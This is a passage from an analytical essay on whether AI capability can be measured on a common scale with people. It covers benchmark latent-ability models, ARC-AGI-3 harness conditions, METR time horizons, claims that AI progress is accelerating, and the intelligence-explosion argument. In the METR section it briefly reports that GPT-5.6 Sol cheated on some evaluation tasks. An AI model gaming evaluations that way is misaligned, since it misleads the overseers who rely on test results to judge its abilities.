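g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − D)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the as are the benchmark's weights for them. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from pure guessing, which is 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. Someone whose weighted abilities add up to exactly D would score 62.5 per cent on such an exam. Because the formula adds the abilities up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which doing well on a benchmark requires all the relevant abilities at once, as process overlap theory proposes for people, but the calculation did not converge on an answer.

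Even the simpler version had too little data. In a grid of every test-taker and every benchmark, only 6 per cent of the cells contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six. At first, repeated runs of the calculation disagreed about what the four abilities were. The lab therefore added two assumptions, which statisticians call priors:

- Human groups have a fixed order on every ability. Domain Experts, for example, are at least as good as Skilled Generalists at everything.
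- Each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the last. The data can overrule this assumption but not the first.

With both in place, every run produced the same four abilities, and the model predicted unseen scores much better than a single scale did. The lab then compared the best AI models with nine human tiers, which now included committees of people and two groups of high-school students.

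| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best AI models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people and near the generalists, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science exams, research mathematics | Above all nine tiers, with a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with the generalists |
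| Legacy question answering | Older, easier sets of questions | Below people, but no recent model has taken these tests |

The models' lead in science overstates their scientific ability. On one chemistry benchmark, people with a PhD in the field scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent. But every model since 2023 has scored above the human groups on this ability, and the 2023 models were not better than scientists at research. The lab attributes the lead to exams that reward broad recall of a whole field, which is only part of doing research.

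Four of the ten final runs fitted the scores as well as the other six but placed the human groups, on average, 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.71 units higher on fluid intelligence. The best models had probably passed an average person at fluid intelligence according to the six runs, but not according to the four. The four runs also implied that models would soon pass every human group, including committees of experts, on agentic capabilities.

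The positions of the leading AI models stayed nearly the same between the two sets of runs, as did people's positions in science, where the data include more human scores. The disagreement therefore mostly reflects too few people having taken the other tests, and it doesn't show that a common scale is impossible. But there is not yet enough data to tell whether the best models of August 2026 were better or worse than an average person at abstract puzzles.

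More human scores would help with this, but not with two other limitations. Because the order is fixed, the model cannot show average people beating experts at anything. It also assumes that each benchmark has the same difficulty and the same set of weights for people and machines. A fair comparison would need to establish this invariance.

### ARC-AGI and its human players

François Chollet tried to make the ARC-AGI puzzles a fair test for both people and machines. They use no language, assume only basic concepts that nearly everyone has, such as that of an object, and are designed so that nobody can solve them by remembering facts. In the first two versions, test-takers see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid. The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of games without instructions, so players have to discover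 the rules and the goal.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of the games, though this is true of people as a group. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 9 of 13 testers finished every level of one game, but only 2 of 12 did so in another. A machine that scores 100 per cent has matched the best of a dozen people at each game, which is much harder than matching an average person.

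The games also measure efficiency by counting how many actions a player needs. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after machines could finish the games.

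That result came from one of two test conditions. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and controls what earlier information it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other condition uses the developer's own settings, which also preserve the model's earlier reasoning. The December scores in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

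| Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Comparing scores from different columns is misleading. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from keeping its reasoning.

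The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. The developers' settings seem fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their reasoning between moves instead of having to continue from written notes. But neither setup matches the conditions a person works under, and there is no rule for how much memory a machine should have to make the test equally hard for both.

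Average people score about 60 per cent on the second version of the older grid puzzles. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 per cent with a language model of 176 billion parameters. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent. A system that small can do very little else, so skill at these puzzles does not require much general ability.

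ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expects many failures on open-ended tasks. Hong's test of real work two months later fits Marcus's prediction.

### Human tests for machines

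One seemingly direct way to compare a machine with people is to give it an IQ test. The journalist Maxim Lott gives such tests to language models and publishes the results on his website, Tracking AI. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a test that Mensa Norway offers online, but 116 on one that Lott had kept off the internet. The first score would put a person ahead of about 99 per cent of the population and the second ahead of about 86 per cent. The model may have seen the public questions during training, or the private test may have been harder for it.

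Leaked questions are not the only problem with giving machines IQ tests. Legg and Hutter argued that a machine could score well and still be useless at everything else. There is also hardly anyone to compare a machine with at the high scores that matter to the intelligence explosion argument. In a sample of 2,000 people, only about three would score above 145.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a broader comparison in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test has ten categories of ability, such as knowledge, reasoning, memory and vision, taken from a theory of human abilities that draws on Carroll's work. Each category is worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

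Each category is capped at 10 points, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory. The cap avoids one weakness of an average, but weighting the categories equally is still a choice. A person who could remember nothing from one day to the next would lose only 10 points, yet could hardly hold a job. The categories also reflect how abilities group together in people, and abilities may group differently in AI. Because a well-educated adult already scores the maximum of 100, the test can show that a machine has reached the human level but not how far it has exceeded it.

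### The argument that AI has already reached the human level

Some writers think we can recognise human-level intelligence without a scale. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued in the journal *Nature* that large language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for their university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* set out the main steps:

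1. General intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It requires breadth across many fields and reasonable depth in each.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike mind. No individual person is perfect or masters everything.
3. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
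4. The evidence comes in tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. Language models have reached the first two.

Evidence for the first tier could include an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The case for the third tier has become stronger since February. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

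This argument depends less on measurement than Chalmers's first premise does. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and rely on clear cases, such as that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. If they are right, some machines are generally intelligent, as people are, but it doesn't follow that any machine ranks above or below an average person.

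In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that success on tests is not the same as the flexibility and reliability that general intelligence originally meant. Their best evidence comes from judgements of whether news sources are reliable. Language models often gave the same ratings as people but used different criteria, and they stayed confident where people held back because the evidence was poor. Invariance is meant to exclude cases like this, in which equal scores come from different processes and would diverge when evidence was lacking.

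Other parts of their reply have held up poorly. They played down AI's mathematical results, arguing that some of the problems it had solved were obscure rather than hard, but that objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also wrote that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning. Their doubts about reliability in everyday work have held up better.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and machines as two black boxes. He argues that we can explain language models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence, because we know that they work by predicting text, but that we have no such explanation of human behaviour. This seems too strong, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. We can also know how engineers trained a model without knowing how it solves a problem. Bergen, who co-wrote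 the *Nature* article, says that nobody has a detailed account of how these models' abilities emerged.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of the point in a comment on Daily Nous. Like Chollet, he denies that an enormous table of ready-made answers would be intelligent, even if it passed every written test, so behaviour alone cannot establish that something is intelligent. When we infer that another person is intelligent, we also rely on knowing that they have a brain like ours. On this view, the same exam result is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine, and treating the two differently isn't prejudice.

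These objections matter less to the explosion argument than to the *Nature* article, because Chalmers based the argument on a behavioural definition of intelligence. A machine that designed better machines would start an explosion whether or not it understood what it was doing. A table of ready-made answers, however, could not keep designing better machines for long, because it would have no answers about machines its makers had never imagined.

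Other critics doubt that general intelligence is a single thing that machines could have. In the same discussion, Kenny Easwaran points out that Chen and colleagues assume people have general intelligence and set aside the opposite view as too remote from most debates about AI. Daniel Story notes that they define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when critics count tasks that require a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another. That fits the four-ability results, in which the same models scored above every human group on one ability and below most of them on another.

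### Tests that people choose

The way researchers choose tests lends some support to Dennett's worry that any measure people devise will be too centred on people. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and machines can't, because it wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and general intelligence. When machines catch up, it writes a new test, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Tests chosen this way will nearly always show machines behind at first. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's single scale had the opposite bias, because it left out the tests that people find easiest.

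Chalmers defended human-centred measures because they capture what people care about. He also answered that the singularity argument might work on a less human-centred measure, one that humans had not devised, and that Dennett had given no reason to deny any of its premises. A human-centred measure may even be the right one for the premise that machines will reach the human level, since that premise is about matching people at what people do.

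It is less suitable for the later premises. A test of tasks people can do gives full marks to every machine that can do them all, so it cannot distinguish a machine slightly more intelligent than people from one far more intelligent. Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, leaves some room above the human level, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than half as many actions as the typical successful player. But every game has a shortest solution, which sets a ceiling, as perfect play does in Hutter's example of noughts and crosses.

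## Whether differences in capability have a meaningful size

Even a test that was equally fair to people and machines might show only which of them was better, not by how much. The proportionality thesis and any claim that AI progress is speeding up both depend on comparing the sizes of improvements. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether test scores can support such comparisons between people, and the same question now applies to AI models.

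### Michell's challenge

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists assume abilities are quantities and hardly ever test the assumption. In his view, researchers should find out whether an attribute is a quantity before they devise ways to measure it. Psychologists instead went straight to devising tests, and Stevens's broad definition of measurement made the omission easy to overlook.

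Lengths are quantities because they add up. A 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod laid end to end are as long as a 5-metre rod. Military ranks are ordered, but no amount of rank separates a major from a captain or a captain from a lieutenant. Michell argues that intelligence could be like military rank, and that good test results would look much the same if it were.

In 1964, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that one can sometimes infer the size of gaps in ability from the order of results, even though abilities can't be laid end to end as lengths can. Their method, conjoint measurement, uses two things that jointly affect a result, such as a model's ability and a task's difficulty. The table gives invented success rates.

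| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | | 30% | |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Model C | | 80% | | ? |

B does as well on task 2 as A does on task 1, so B's lead over A exactly makes up for the extra difficulty of task 2. C does as well on task 2 as B does on task 1, so C's lead over B makes up for the same extra difficulty and must be the same size. We can check this with tasks 3 and 4. B's lead over A also makes up for the extra difficulty of task 4 compared with task 3. C's equal lead over B should do the same, so C should succeed at task 4 as often as B does at task 3, which is half the time. If C succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, no amounts of ability and difficulty can be added up to fit the results.

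Michell welcomed this method because it makes the assumption testable, but few psychologists have used it. Real scores contain chance errors, so when a check fails, it is hard to tell whether the assumption is false or the errors caused the failure.

Another reply to Michell relies on a model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, which is the item response formula with the same slope for every question. One extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question, so the gap between two people is the same whichever questions they answer. Supporters see this as a probabilistic form of conjoint measurement. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued in 2004 that fitting such models does test whether an ability is a quantity, though only together with the model's other assumptions.

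Michell responded with what he called the Rasch paradox. If people made no chance errors, each would pass every question below their level and fail every question above it, and the results would only rank them. All the information about the size of the gaps between people therefore comes from the errors. It would be odd if removing errors from measurements of a quantity taught researchers less about it.

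### How an assumed curve sets the units

In an August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for Forethought, argued that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. He distinguished two inferences, one from a score to the ability a test measures and another from that ability to what people care about. A ranking can be right even if both inferences are somewhat imprecise. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but hardly anyone would call them 50 per cent better, since that would require both inferences to be nearly exact.

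On traditional IQ tests, the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test makers chose a curve that makes them equal. They rank people by their raw scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so that a score of 100 is better than that of half the population, 115 better than 84 per cent and 130 better than 98 per cent.

Epoch AI's index starts from benchmark scores instead of ranks, but it also depends on the curve used to relate scores to ability. On the logistic curve, the gap in ability between scores of 50 and 88 per cent is twice the gap between 27 and 50 per cent. Two other S-shaped curves give different ratios.

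| Curve | From 27 to 50% | From 50 to 88% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

The two less familiar curves each fit a simple kind of task. Suppose a model needs one good idea to solve a problem, and such ideas occur to it at random. If its ability is the logarithm of the average number of good ideas, its chance of having at least one follows the complementary log-log curve. Now suppose a single mistake makes the model fail, and its ability is minus the logarithm of the average number of mistakes. Its chance of making none follows the log-log curve. Benchmarks probably include both kinds of task, so there may be no single correct curve.

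Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem overall. Models' scores on the index correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so another curve would not change the shape of the graph much. But he also shows why ranks would be a bad measure of speed. A developer that released its improvements as 100 small upgrades would raise the highest rank by 100 places, while releasing the same improvements all at once would raise it by only one.

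New benchmarks can distort the index in a similar way. If progress slowed while benchmark makers wrote tests that detected smaller and smaller differences, the index might still rise in a straight line. Epoch AI's calculation can correct for this because it estimates a slope for each benchmark. But the correction works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted and stretched, which Lewis doubts.

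### Rasch models and Mokken scaling

Researchers could get better units by using only benchmarks with the same slope, so that the Rasch model applied. Epoch AI's benchmarks have very different slopes. With the slopes quoted earlier, ten extra points on the index multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. If the slopes were equal, ten points would multiply the odds by the same amount on every benchmark, and the unit would have a definite meaning. But it would still only measure success on benchmark questions, and a model with twice the odds of answering maths questions correctly isn't necessarily twice as good at maths.

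Mokken scaling makes much weaker assumptions. It requires only that a more capable model never have a lower expected score on any benchmark, and each benchmark's curve can have any shape that meets this condition. Researchers can therefore include benchmarks that the Rasch model would exclude, but they get only a ranking. Epoch AI's index falls between the two. Unlike Mokken scaling, it assumes a logistic curve, but it allows different slopes, so it lacks the Rasch model's simple unit.

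Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. There is a reasonable case that this holds for benchmark performance. The index predicts most benchmark scores well, and on any one benchmark, ten points multiply the odds of success by the same factor wherever a model starts. But this depends on the curve used to relate the index to scores, and Epoch AI says that other things people care about may not be linear in the index.

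Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with more familiar units. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it arrives at the figure:

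1. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the system's success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is the same as Epoch AI's, with logarithms of time in place of capability and difficulty:

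chance of success = σ(α(ln h − ln t))

Here h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person takes to do the task. If α is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of four hours would then succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI system usually finishes several times faster than a person. It also does not reflect differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Both people and, in effect, GPT-5 had far more time to build skill at some of these tasks than at others.

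Time has a true zero, so it seems to make sense to say that one model's horizon is twice another's. Lewis accepts this but doubts that the horizon is proportional to capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

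On a logarithmic scale, by contrast, Opus 4.5 is 8.2 doublings above one minute, and Opus 4.6 is only 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5. This seems much more sensible, but a logarithmic scale has no zero, so the starting point is arbitrary. If we start from one second instead, Opus 4.5 is 14.1 doublings above it.

The two horizons are also very uncertain. A note for METR (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. But Lewis's argument does not depend on these two models, because any quantity that more than doubles at every step gains more in the latest step than in all the earlier ones together.

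### Why human task times grow exponentially

Lewis suggests that exponential growth in time horizons may reveal more about people than about AI. Each equal increase in a task's difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, which is proportional to 10^(difficulty − ability). Someone who knows the times tables answers 7 × 8 in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem from a doctoral exam.

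Suppose each step on a scale of difficulty makes a task take a typical professional ten times as long. A task of difficulty 1 takes ten minutes, one of difficulty 2 takes 100 minutes and one of difficulty 3 takes 1,000. A model that improves by one step a year improves at a constant rate on this scale, but its horizon grows tenfold every year.

Some evidence supports this account. As it predicts, more able people answer test questions faster by a roughly constant multiple. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired professionals at tasks taken from METR's code. The length of a task therefore depends on who does it, and a task that takes one group of professionals two hours might take another group one hour.

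Lewis acknowledges that people could instead be bad at judging capability. Eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness, and intuitions about skill might work the same way. Employers pay by the hour, so someone interested in the value of work might prefer to count hours. His test shows that the time horizon conflicts with ordinary judgements of how much better one model is than another. But it can't show that the logarithm is correct, because it relies on intuitions about the size of gaps, as Chalmers did when he chose among intelligence measures.

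Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in time horizon may not represent equal increases in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

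### How fast horizons are growing

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. An error as large as the spread between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor and the doubling time is unaffected. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people.

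The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Scoring can matter too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

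METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or increases roughly tenfold each year. METR's original study found a doubling every seven months, or a little more than a threefold increase each year.

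These figures apply mainly to tasks whose answers software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In an earlier study that METR describes, time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

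Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant proportional gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the measured speed of progress depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of scale.

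### Claims of acceleration

When Epoch AI's index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months. A graph of the index is therefore fairly straight, while a graph of the horizon in hours curves steeply upwards, even though the two measures largely agree. People who look only at the second graph may think they are seeing an explosion.

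A steepening of the straight line is harder to dismiss, but interpreting it as faster progress still requires equal units. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from both internal and public benchmarks. In April 2026, it compared the trend before and after two breakpoints to see whether the pace had changed with Claude Mythos Preview.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Increase |
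|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3-fold |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the steeper line depends almost entirely on one new model. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it. This suggests that a single model was a poor basis for estimating a new trend. It doesn't show that progress at the frontier had slowed, because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview.

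Choosing the breakpoint more carefully would not solve the problem of units. The 1.9-fold acceleration would disappear if each point above Opus 4.5's level represented 54 per cent as much improvement as a point below it.

A later study with more data, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on an eleven-week investigation inside the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to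 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. All these estimates are above 1, which is fairly good evidence that scores rose faster, but they all depend on the assumption that each point on the index represents the same increase in capability.

The best-known acceleration began in 2024, when developers started to release models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for it on four measures: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, a combined score for mathematics, and WeirdML, a test in which models write unusual machine-learning programs. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, the best fit was usually one straight line for reasoning models and another for older models, and the reasoning models improved two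 to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

Lewis thinks a change in the tests could explain much of this. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Their slopes were also about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks. The calculation is meant to allow for steeper slopes, but if the new benchmarks also measure a somewhat different ability, a change in what counts as capability may appear in the results as faster progress.

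METR's tasks changed in a similar way as models improved. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions that take a few seconds or minutes, and most of the others are longer projects. Suppose a model's success rate on single actions rises from 90 to 95 per cent. If a project consists of ten such actions and fails if any one of them fails, the model's success rate on projects rises from 35 to 60 per cent, a gain five times as large. METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, so steady improvement may seem to speed up when models move from single actions to projects.

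Fitting a single curve also means that a model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its time horizon by about a quarter. Better results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive. It accounts for the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope and did not change when reasoning models arrived. But Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. A real acceleration in mathematics and programming, with little elsewhere, would fit these results as well as Lewis's account does. The agreement between the index and the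 time horizon cannot show which account is right, since both moved towards reasoning tasks at about the same time.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how these questions are answered. The METR note points out that an AI system able to do any task would have an infinite time horizon, so doublings might have to get faster at some point. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumed speedup can move the date at which AI automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

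### Money and time saved

Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure of AI progress, because it has a true zero and people already care about it. Economists can ask how much customers will pay for a better model, or how many people lose their jobs, without first defining capability. But prices also depend on competition. If a rival released an equally good model for free, customers would stop paying for the original, even though it could still do everything it did before. In winner-takes-all markets, such as professional sport, a small advantage can bring an enormous reward. The value of a task can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it.

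Measuring the time saved avoids part of the problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

This figure does not depend on how anyone scores the programs, because both groups reached the same result. It is therefore a meaningful ratio, unlike a ratio of two scores on Epoch AI's index. But it comes from one pilot study of one task, and a harder target might have given a different ratio, or none if one group could never reach it.

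Comparisons of this kind suit the explosion argument because they measure how much a machine speeds up AI research, but they don't remove the need for units of capability altogether. If one generation takes a year to build the next, and the next takes six months to build its own successor, progress has accelerated only if the second improvement was more than half as large as the first.

### What thermometers needed

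The history of temperature measurement shows that people can start with a rough ordering and end up with a ratio scale. The philosopher Hasok Chang recounts this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In the eighteenth century, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to test which thermometer fluid expanded most evenly with temperature. Equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° should mix to 50°, and mercury thermometers read closer to that than alcohol ones did. But the test assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, and nobody could check that without a reliable thermometer.

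In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault used a test that needed fewer assumptions. He checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. This gave physicists a reason to prefer air, though it did not prove that air expands evenly. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. Physicists could then calculate how far an air thermometer departed from the true scale and correct for it.

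Researchers could apply Regnault's test to AI now by building two indexes from separate sets of benchmarks and checking whether both show the same gaps between models. Epoch AI's study of acceleration comes close to doing this, and one of its four measures, WeirdML, did not match the other three. Even perfect agreement would be only a first step, because two indexes can share a distortion if their benchmarks come from the same period and test similar skills.

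Kelvin's step required a theory, and there is no equivalent theory of intelligence. Lewis sees one hopeful sign in scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and how accurately it predicts text. Researchers can also repeat experiments on an AI model, reset it and remove parts of it, which they cannot do with people. But he lists several reasons to expect slower progress than in thermometry. Thermometers disagreed by small amounts, whereas one measure of AI rises in a straight line and another rises exponentially. There are few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water. Benchmark makers also choose tasks with current models in mind, so the measuring instrument changes along with what it measures.

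Until there is such a theory, people may still be able to rank some gaps by size without measuring them. In Lewis's example, most people would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, that the United States is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence requires only this kind of judgement, since it compares two gaps, but his proportionality thesis compares the gains at every generation, and many of those may be too similar to rank without measurement.

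## Whether the ability to improve AI brings other abilities with it

Chalmers suggested programming as an ability that might amplify itself, which he calls G, but programming is only part of improving AI. The ability to do AI research as a whole, including choosing what to try, building it and testing it, is a better candidate. AI systems already do a good deal of this work. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. So there is now some evidence on whether better AI speeds up the next round of AI research, and on which other abilities, which Chalmers calls H, improve along with G.

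### Returns to research

Since 2025, Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought have modelled this feedback without a measure of intelligence. Their models track software efficiency, which doubles when new methods match the performance of older ones with half the computing power. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power a developer uses.

Efficiency matters because much recent progress has come from it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

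The behaviour of the Forethought models depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of past research doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles the number of researchers. The next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research, but twice as many researchers finish it in the same time, so efficiency grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the research required, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more. The table assumes the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

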